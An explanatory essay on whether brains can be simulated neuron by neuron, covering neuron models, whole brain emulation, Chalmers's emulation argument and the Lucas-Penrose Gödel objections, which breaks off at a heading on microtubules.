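# Can a computer simulate a brain neuron by neuron, and would that make AI a matter of time?

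## Neurons, models of neurons, and what it means to simulate a brain

Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a computer could simulate a human brain neuron by neuron. If it could, a further question is whether human-level AI, meaning AI at least as capable as an average human, is only a matter of time.

Both depend on what neurons do and on how much of it a computer model has to include.

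### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals to other cells. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a university textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes a typical neuron as having three parts. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The cell body, or soma, combines them. A long thin fibre called the axon carries the output away. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, a single neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others.

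Whether a neuron fires depends on its membrane potential, the voltage difference between the inside of the cell and its surroundings. At rest it is about −65 millivolts (mV). A signal arriving at an excitatory synapse raises it by around 1 mV before it drifts back, and a signal at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. The threshold for firing is 20 to 30 mV above rest, so some 20 to 50 excitatory signals have to arrive within a short time to reach it. The voltage then rises by about 100 mV and falls again within one or two milliseconds, a pulse called a spike or action potential. The spike travels along the axon without changing shape. During the spike and just after it, the neuron cannot fire again, however strong the input.

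The spikes of any one neuron look almost identical, so the information is in their number and timing, not their shape.

At most synapses in the vertebrate brain, the spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a tiny gap between the neurons. The chemical binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which opens channels in its membrane. Ions flow through these channels and change the neuron's voltage. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, which carry electrical current directly from one cell to the other.

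Plasticity also makes the brain harder to model. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which is how the brain forms lasting memories. In some synapses, the change depends on which of the two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put the number of chemical species known to take part in plasticity at about 200, but say many may be redundant versions of a few core functions. They suggest that a simulated brain with fixed synapses would resemble a badly confused person unable to form new memories.

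The other complication is neuromodulators, signalling chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides (small proteins) that change how neurons respond and can act without a direct synapse. They can switch a network from one stable firing pattern to another, so the same wiring can behave differently depending on the chemicals around it.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, and Scientific American puts the number of synapses at some 100 trillion. The fruit fly brain has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, all of which researchers have now mapped. Such a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them is called a connectome. The human neuron count is uncertain. It comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains are only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A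 later study of five elderly women, using the same counting technique, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure but recommended that scientists use it with caution. The dispute matters little for simulation, because the highest of these estimates is about 1.6 times the lowest, whereas different views of how much detail each neuron needs change the size of the task by factors of hundreds or thousands.

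### A point neuron, step by step

A point neuron is a model that treats the whole cell as one unit with no shape, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. The most common simple version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It represents the cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, beside a resistor, through which charge leaks away. The section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* of *Neuronal Dynamics* derives its equation from elementary circuit theory:

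τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current and R the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage decays when input stops, and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. The model also has a rule that when u reaches the threshold, the computer records a spike and resets u to a lower value.

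A computer solves the equation by moving forward in small steps of length Δt:

new u = u + (Δt / τ) · [−(u − u_rest) + R · I]

Suppose that τ is 10 ms, the resting and reset voltages are both −65 mV, and the threshold is −45 mV. A steady current makes R · I equal to 30 mV. With time steps of 2 ms, Δt / τ is 0.2, and the calculation goes as follows.

| Time at start of step | Voltage (mV) | Pull towards rest (mV) | Push from input (mV) | Change: 0.2 × sum (mV) | New voltage (mV) |
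|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −65.0 | 0 | +30 | +6.0 | −59.0 |
| 2 ms | −59.0 | −6.0 | +30 | +4.8 | −54.2 |
| 4 ms | −54.2 | −10.8 | +30 | +3.8 | −50.4 |
| 6 ms | −50.4 | −14.6 | +30 | +3.1 | −47.3 |
| 8 ms | −47.3 | −17.7 | +30 | +2.5 | −44.8: spike, reset to −65 |

The model neuron fires after 10 ms and keeps firing about 100 times a second if the current continues. The exact solution of the equation gives 11 ms, so the coarse steps cause an error of about a tenth. Steps of 1 ms remove most of it. With half the current, the push is only 15 mV, so the voltage levels off at −50 mV and the neuron never fires.

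To simulate a network, the computer does this for every neuron at every step. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of every downstream neuron by a small amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the model includes plasticity, another rule adjusts those strengths as the simulation runs. At this level of detail, simulating a brain neuron by neuron means repeating these updates.

Gerstner and colleagues say the model leaves out adaptation (real neurons often fire more slowly under steady input), firing in bursts, the changes in the membrane that follow a spike, and the cell's spatial structure. In a point neuron, an input has the same effect wherever on the dendrites it lands.

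### What a compartment model adds

The more detailed tradition goes back to 1952, when the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the squid's giant axon. They had found that three currents cross the membrane, one carried by sodium ions, one by potassium ions, and a leak. The sodium and potassium currents pass through channels that open and close depending on the voltage, and the model tracks the probability that each kind is open. Computing one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

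This model's equations produce the spike without a separate rule for it. *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, part of an earlier textbook on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, describes how this happens. An input raises the voltage, which opens sodium channels. Positive sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage further, which opens more channels, and if this feedback is strong enough, a spike begins. Slower processes then end the spike. The sodium channels shut, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage drops below its resting level for a while. The same equations also produce the period in which the neuron is hard to excite again.

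Even the threshold is an approximation. A one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike in the model, while a pulse of 6.9 moves the voltage by less than 10 mV. But the transition is smooth, so a current tuned finely enough between the two values would produce an intermediate response. The model can also fire without excitatory input when an inhibitory current is switched off, which the simple integrate-and-fire neuron cannot do.

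A compartment model extends this treatment to the whole cell. The modeller divides the neuron into many small pieces, each about a hundredth of a millimetre long or less where the branches are dense, and the computer calculates the voltage and currents in each piece and the flow between neighbours. The model can then account for where an input arrives and what else is arriving nearby. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this important because inputs interact within the dendrites in ways that let parts of one neuron act as small networks of their own. By the estimates they cite, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need 240 times as much arithmetic as integrate-and-fire, and dividing the neuron into compartments adds to that.

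### Simulation and emulation

Either kind of neuron can go into a large model that produces brain-like activity, but such a model does not necessarily reproduce a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a distinction from computer science to explain the difference. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at a chosen level of description. Software that emulates an old games console, for instance, copies what the processor and memory do with the stored information. It does not model the currents in the console's circuits, because running the games does not require it.

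They also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state, an update rule that turns the current state and input into the next state, and an output rule that turns the state into output. A second system simulates the first if, given the same start and the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the first system's. It is an emulation if its update rule is also the same as the first system's, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

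Applied strictly, this definition would exclude brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a looser test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that passed would behave in a way that the person's own brain could have, but it would not predict what that person will do on a given day.

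Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw the same distinction using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model can't do this because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

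Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. "Brain simulation" is a convenient general term for any computer model of a brain's activity, however detailed. The most demanding kind is whole brain emulation, which reproduces the internal causal processes of an entire brain closely enough to behave as the brain would.

In principle, people could emulate a brain without understanding how intelligence works. They would need a complete inventory of its parts, their present state, and the local rules by which they affect one another, and the behaviour of the whole should then follow. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis, and concede that in practice builders would need a fair amount of theory, if only to know which data to collect and whether the emulation was working.

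### Levels of detail

Which parts belong in the inventory? The 2008 report sets out eleven levels, from abstract modules of information processing at level 1 to quantum mechanics at level 11. Levels 1 to 3 describe whole regions or the average activity of groups of neurons. From level 4 the model includes individual spikes, and from there each level keeps what the previous one had and adds to it. The ones that matter most for the debate are these:

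| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, when each one fires, and the changing state of synapses; mostly point neurons |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within the cell; compartment models |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry, in each compartment |
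| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models at the abstract end of this scale need relatively little computing power, but building them takes a great deal of understanding, because someone has to know what each brain region computes. Models closer to the molecular end use simpler, better-known rules but need far more data and computation.

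At the workshop behind the report, held in Oxford in May 2007, the organisers informally polled participants on the level that whole brain emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be somewhere in levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about abstract models, and two thought that a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9, which track the states of protein complexes and their locations in the cell. John Fiala, who introduced the scale at the workshop, argued that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute to computation probably requires level 6 or higher.

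This poll is often the best available answer to the question, but it is weak evidence. The report thanks thirteen participants by name, several of them already known for their interest in the project, and they gave opinions rather than test results. About seventeen years later, no measurement has replaced it. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central unresolved question, and their candidates include gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells).

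### Scale separation

Simulating a brain at any level above the atom means assuming that the finer detail can be left out. This assumption holds if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that one can predict its large-scale behaviour without tracking every smaller-scale detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom use two physical systems to show when a simulation can leave out small-scale detail. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating field of light. The beam's modes, the patterns in which the light can oscillate, grow and decay according to their own equations, so an accurate simulation can use those equations and ignore the individual atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale as well. Digital computers are like the laser in this respect, because engineers design them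 so that small variations in current don't change the logic.

Whether the brain has a suitable cut-off, a scale below which details can be simplified, is an empirical question. If it does, perhaps at the synapse, where a few numbers might stand in for the detailed chemistry, an emulation can stop there. If it doesn't, a model at any scale will omit influences that matter, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this would make whole brain emulation infeasible.

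Some of the findings they report bear on the issue but don't settle it. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This counts against models that average over groups of neurons, but is less of a problem for level 4 and beyond, which include every neuron. However, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a model neuron in 2003 that has only two variables and reproduces 21 of the firing features on his list, against 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Something simpler may therefore be able to replace much of the channel machinery in modelling the timing of spikes. But the comparison covers only a current applied to the cell body, and leaves out the dendrites and synapses, where most of the disputed detail lies.

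### Three senses of "feasible"

People who argue over whether brain simulation is feasible often mean different things by the word.

Simulating a brain is feasible in the weakest sense if physics allows it. The usual support for this kind of feasibility is the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised digital computer) can compute whatever a physical system computes. But an idealised computer has unlimited memory and time, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is practical.

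A stronger sense is that some future technology could achieve it. Someone would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working model, and run it, all with real instruments and machines of finite size. A simulation could be possible in principle but beyond any future technology. Physics may well permit a simulation of every particle in a brain, which would plausibly reproduce whatever the brain does, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the computing demands at the quantum level may be impossible to meet, and that quantum limits on scanning may be an even worse obstacle.

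The strongest sense is that people are likely to do it. That depends on money, motives and patience as well as technology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. It also depends on what else people build in the meantime. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that forecasters should consider the risk of other technologies overtaking whole brain emulation, and gave artificial intelligence as an example.

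## The case that brains can be simulated and AI must therefore come

If people could build a working copy of a human brain, they would have a machine that does what a human can do, even if nobody had worked out how intelligence arises. For many people this is reason enough to think that AI is coming sooner or later. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the thought into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He calls it the emulation argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

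1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So AI will arrive before long, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean AI of human level or above. A defeater is something that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build AI. The argument is the first stage of a longer argument in which human-level AI leads to AI far beyond human level, but it doesn't depend on the later stages.

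### The support for each premise

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and livers are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He does not mean that the brain resembles a computer or follows a program.

This makes the premise hard to deny. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining opposition comes from a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical, such as consciousness, changes what the brain does. If this were true, a model of every physical part would leave out one of the causes of behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. He adds that people might be able to emulate the nonphysical processes too, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

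Chalmers gives two arguments that we will be able to emulate a brain. The first, from physics, is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes (the behaviour of the smallest physical parts) as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's smallest parts will emulate the machine. The second, from the record of science, is that people keep understanding biological machines better and simulating them more accurately, and he sees no sign of a limit.

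The argument from physics supports the claim that emulation is possible in principle, but the claim that people will be able to do it rests mostly on the trend of scientific progress. Simulating a brain particle by particle may take far more computation than any real computer could do. Past progress suggests that people will find more efficient methods, but it can't show that the brain has a simpler description that would still reproduce its behaviour.

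The remaining premise, that an emulation would be AI, is nearly true by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean something that reproduces at least the approximate behaviour of the original. An emulated human brain would therefore behave roughly as humans do, and he counts anything that behaves that way as AI.

### What Chalmers stipulates

That last step works because Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical output a system produces and the output it would produce in other situations. He adopts this measure to set aside an objection by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers answers that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Even Searle writes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the brain's operations can obviously be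 simulated on a digital computer.

A short wiki article by Fabiano, *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, calls the assumption about consciousness perhaps the most debated of all. The dispute affects the argument only if intelligent behaviour requires consciousness and a computer model cannot have it. The model would then fail to behave like a person, so it would not be an emulation in Chalmers's sense. That would undermine the premise that people can build one.

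Chalmers also stipulates that "before long" means "within centuries". He considers this conservative, since many advocates of the idea expect AI within decades. In 2010 he thought that human-level AI would be surprising within three decades, but more likely than not before 2100. Because the argument allows centuries, the common criticism that current technology is nowhere near emulating a brain does little to weaken it.

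Chalmers's premises are about what people will be able to do, but his conclusion is about what will happen. He connects the two with the principle that people who are able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Defeaters are the cases where one of these conditions fails. For example, people might lose interest in AI or ban it, or a nuclear war might destroy the technology they need.

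Chalmers restricts defeaters to whatever stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. If anything that prevented AI counted, the argument would establish only that AI will come unless something prevents it. If no one were able to emulate a brain, that would not be a defeater, and the argument would simply be wrong. But he admits that the boundary is blurred where resources are concerned. Suppose that an emulation is technically possible but costs more than the world economy produces. One could say that people have the capacity but lack the money, in which case the argument holds, or that they never had the capacity, in which case a premise is false.

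The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper, which Chalmers answered in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that humanity would probably end before AI arrived, through disease, weapons or environmental destruction, or because we live in a simulation whose creators will shut it down. Chalmers replied that this might be so, but that he was content with a conclusion that holds in the absence of defeaters. Prinz's objection, even if correct, doesn't refute any of the three premises. It does show that the conclusion falls short of a forecast, which would also require knowing how likely the defeaters are.

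### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Chalmers's claim that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes needs its own support. People often appeal to the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system computes. A Turing machine follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Sandberg and Bostrom call the thesis the basis for brain emulation. If the brain's activity consists of computing some function, a Turing machine can compute the same function, and so can an ordinary computer with enough memory and time.

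Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did not establish this thesis in the 1930s, despite its name. Their own thesis was about what a person can calculate by rote with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience, and it leaves open what other physical systems can do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland points out that neither man formulated the physical version, and he recommends avoiding the name. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version in 1985, according to which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any physical system that needs only finite means.

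Confusing the two has made the case for computability look stronger than it is. Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher, complained that some people who believe the mind is a computation treat the Church-Turing thesis as mathematical proof of their view. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, cites the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a standard computer with enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" relation between inputs and outputs. Turing's results contradict this. Every Turing machine either stops eventually or runs forever, so a definite rule assigns "yes" to the ones that stop and "no" to the rest, but no Turing machine can give the correct answer in every case.

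Some imaginary machines could solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether an ordinary Turing machine ever stops, it writes down a 0, simulates that machine, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the machine stops, so the answer is on the tape after two moments. Logic does not rule out such a device, so whether the physical Church–Turing thesis is true depends on what physics allows.

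Piccinini distinguishes a modest version of the physical thesis from a bold one. The modest version covers only systems that compute. He finds it plausible for anything neuroscientists study, because there is little evidence that anyone could build a machine that computes more than a Turing machine can. The proposed designs also need exotic conditions, such as strangely curved spacetime, that a small organ is unlikely to have access to. But the modest version can't be applied to the brain until someone has shown that the brain computes.

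The bold version covers all physical systems, including the brain. Piccinini argues that it is false, or at least that nobody has stated it in a form that is true. A Turing machine can't produce genuine randomness. It also works with discrete symbols, whereas the equations of physics describe quantities that vary continuously.

Chalmers does not need such a strong thesis, because an emulation only has to reproduce behaviour approximately. Scientists routinely use computers to approximate continuous systems, and Piccinini treats this as separate from the Church-Turing thesis. In a simple case such as the point neuron, shorter time steps bring the calculated time of a spike as close to the exact time as needed.

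Sandberg and Bostrom's test is that a simulation's errors stay below the brain's own noise, and rounding errors easily meet it. If a computer stores a quantity in M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 · log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. With 16 bits, the 100 mV range of a spike divides into about 65,000 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. Recordings of the brain's electrical fields have background noise of tens of microvolts, which is much larger than errors of this size. Sandberg and Bostrom would add randomness with a random number generator, or with a physical device if necessary. They rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need analogue hardware or true randomness. These estimates are informal and assume that what looks like noise in the brain carries no hidden information.

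The case for computability therefore rests partly on a lack of counterexamples. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "Yes" side of a planned debate book, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. It concludes that there is "no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence". This is a fair answer to someone who claims to have proved AI impossible, but it does not show that thinking is computable, because a process can be non-computable even if no one has proved it.

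Sandberg and Bostrom warn that simulating the brain may be impractical even if the brain is computable. For example, some theorists believe that microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, carry out quantum computation. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this very unlikely, but calculate that if the brain's neurons contain about 10^16 microtubules, and each stores one quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) bits of memory to emulate them. That number has about three quadrillion digits, so the emulation would be possible on a Turing machine, which has an endless tape, but not on any real computer.

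The physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain can do things no Turing machine can. Chalmers replies that his argument would still hold, because it doesn't require AI to be a computer program. If the brain relies on some non-computational physical process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. He gives a similar answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who places human minds above the level of a Turing machine and AI at that level. With this reply, Chalmers can keep his prediction that AI will come, but he has to give up the claim that a computer can simulate a brain.

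### Copying a brain without understanding it

In 2010 Chalmers thought the biggest obstacle to AI was software, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Emulation offers a way around this, because a faithful copy of a brain would use the same algorithms as the brain, even if the people who made the copy didn't know what they were.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation's builder doesn't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. The builder needs to know only how it is organised and how it responds to signals, in the form of a database of parts and a set of local update rules. If, for example, the brain ties separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons oscillate in step, an emulation with correct model neurons and connections would produce those oscillations even if its builder had never heard of them.

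In "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom saw emulation's well-defined goal as an advantage over other routes to AI, where researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success.

The task is also smaller than copying a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of emulation. One has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, and the other also keeps an individual's memories and skills. Only the first is necessary for AI. An emulated brain that could learn a language and a trade would satisfy Chalmers's premise, even if it remembered nothing of the original person's life.

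An essay in The New Atlantis disputes the idea that a brain can be copied without being understood. It argues that before anyone can simulate a mind completely, they have to know which physical properties of the brain don't affect how its basic working units operate, since a model can leave those out. One cannot find this out just by looking at the tissue more closely. A scan might show a protein in a synapse, but not whether the synapse would work differently without it.

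Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders would need some theory, and propose to find out by experiment which details matter. Researchers would model a small, well-studied piece of the nervous system, such as the retina, at several levels of detail, and compare each model's computations with those of the real tissue. They would not need a theory of intelligence to copy a brain this way, but they would still need to understand a great deal about cells and synapses, and to know what the retina does well enough to recognise a successful copy.

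The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised a related objection to Chalmers, arguing that to design a system more intelligent than ourselves, we would need complete knowledge of ourselves and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that "brute force physical emulation" could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that researchers could develop the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. They could study an emulation more easily than a living brain, because they could stop it, alter it and run it again. But this answers only half of the objection. As Chalmers had noted in 2010, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent, so going beyond human level would take another method.

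### The assumptions, and who denies them

In his *Introduction* to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, guest editor Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen seem to reject both the claim that the brain is a machine and the claim that people will be able to emulate it. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of the assumptions behind whole brain emulation helps identify which ones these critics dispute.

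| Assumption | What has to be true | Premise it supports | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | A Turing machine can compute the brain's activity, or the parts it can't compute have no effect on behaviour | People can emulate the brain | Penrose, Bringsjord, Greenfield |
| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and how they interact is enough, without understanding the whole | The brain is a machine; people can emulate it | The New Atlantis |
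| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore finer detail | People can emulate the brain before long | Greenfield, for any level above the cell's chemistry |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | People can emulate the brain before long | Greenfield |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could really build can run the model | People can emulate the brain before long | Plotnitsky |
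| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | People can emulate the brain; the emulation would be AI | Heylighen |

Nearly every item on the list concerns the premise that people will be able to emulate a brain. A critic can accept that the brain is a machine and that a working copy would be AI, and still reject the conclusion by denying any one of the assumptions about scale or tractability.

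The table leaves out consciousness because Sandberg and Bostrom treat it separately. They think an emulation could do everything a normal human job requires even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true. Only an emulation with experiences of its own would depend on multiple realisability, the principle that different physical systems can have the same mental state. This is consistent with Chalmers, who judges intelligence by behaviour.

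Greenfield objects that neurons keep adapting to new situations, so a model would have to include the chemical machinery that lets them do so. Chalmers agrees that it would, but calls the extra detail a difference in degree, not in kind, and expects people to manage it within centuries. This is a good reply to the claim that adaptation makes simulation impossible in principle. It is weaker as a reply about practice, because enough extra detail can make a computation infeasible.

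Heylighen argues that the brain is inseparable from its surroundings, so simulating it alone would not produce intelligence. Chalmers replies that builders could give the AI a robotic body, or simulate its physical and cultural environment as well, though he concedes that this might take more resources. Heylighen's objection therefore implies a larger job, which makes simulation less tractable, but it doesn't show that the job is impossible.

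Plotnitsky suggests that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning. Chalmers points out that nobody needs an exact copy. He requires only a match to within the brain's ordinary background fluctuations, which is much the same standard that Sandberg and Bostrom set.

Plotnitsky's other worry, that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long, is harder to answer. Chalmers responds that by the end of this century people will more than likely be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the overall architecture of the brain, and a third for the body and its environment, which brings the date to about 2300. He is a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that it might take only decades. He calls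 his own figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and not science, but considers them reasonable. They are the most specific support he gives for "before long".

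## The case that the brain does something no computer can reproduce

Chalmers expects better models and faster machines will eventually be enough to emulate a brain. Some philosophers and physicists think they never will be enough, because part of what the brain does is not computable. If they are right, no program could reproduce that part, however fast the computer or however detailed the scan, and the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false for brains. The best-known argument for this view comes from mathematical logic.

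### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if no one can use it to prove both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in it.

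Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, now known as the system's Gödel sentence. It amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in the system." If the system could prove this, it could also prove that the proof exists, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

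1. A machine has a finite number of parts and kinds of operation. One can therefore write down a formal system whose theorems match the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind. The same argument works against any other machine.

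An obvious response is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever has one that it never adds. Alan Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person could outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas thinks that is enough, because anyone who believes the mind is a machine must accept that it is some particular machine.

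Most critics attack the third step. Gödel proved that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove this conditional about itself. To assert the sentence, it would also have to establish its own consistency, and Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of this within the system. A person whose reasoning matched some formal system would be in the same position. The argument therefore works only if people know that their own reasoning is consistent.

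Lucas thinks people can reasonably claim to be consistent. People do contradict themselves, but he regards these contradictions as mistakes, since people withdraw them when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people do not assert just anything. He adds that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. But he concedes that certainty is out of reach, because intuitive set theory once seemed like common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. His points are good reasons to expect human mathematics to be consistent. A machine with a good record of correcting its errors could have similar reasons to trust itself, without having a proof.

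The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes another difficulty, which the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised in 1967. A person must understand a formal system to construct its Gödel sentence, and a system equivalent to a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answers that other mathematicians and computers could help, but then the comparison is no longer between a machine and a single mind.

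### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a version that does not require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that my reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F, and that I know this.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it establishes only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, the system that consists of F plus the true statement "I am F".
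3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F and know that I am. I both can and cannot establish the sentence, so the supposition is false.

If this argument worked, nobody could discover, even by experiment, that their reasoning matched a particular program. Chalmers finds it much stronger than the earlier versions, but he thinks the contradiction comes from step 2. He shows that anyone who is certain of their own consistency runs into a contradiction, whether or not a computer could model them.

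His proof concerns a reasoner, human or machine, who can do arithmetic, can reason about their own beliefs, and is certain of being consistent. A standard construction produces a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner works out that if they believed G, they would believe both that they believe G and that they do not. Since they are certain they are consistent, they conclude that they do not believe G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so they now believe G and have contradicted themselves.

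The proof does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose cannot blame the contradiction on that assumption. Chalmers concludes that human reasoning may well be sound, but that we can't know this with the certainty Penrose needs.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can make correctable mistakes and still be sound about what they consider "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that the distinction is so clear. He points out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and nobody refuted it until 1890.

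An earlier argument in Penrose's book holds that we can examine F directly, see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, and conclude that F is sound. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a whole brain would take in a statement, run for a while, and output "yes" or "no", with no list of axioms to examine. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain itself, and no one could check them by inspection.

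Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if Lucas were right, it is unclear how much his argument would matter for brain emulation. He accepts that a machine could simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. Chalmers's emulation argument requires only that the simulation approximately match human behaviour. A simulated brain would still count as human-level AI if it failed only on its own Gödel sentence, which would probably be too long for anyone to read. Penrose makes the broader claim that human understanding in general has a non-computational element, and that the brain must therefore contain a physical process that supplies it.

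### Quantum processes in microtubules

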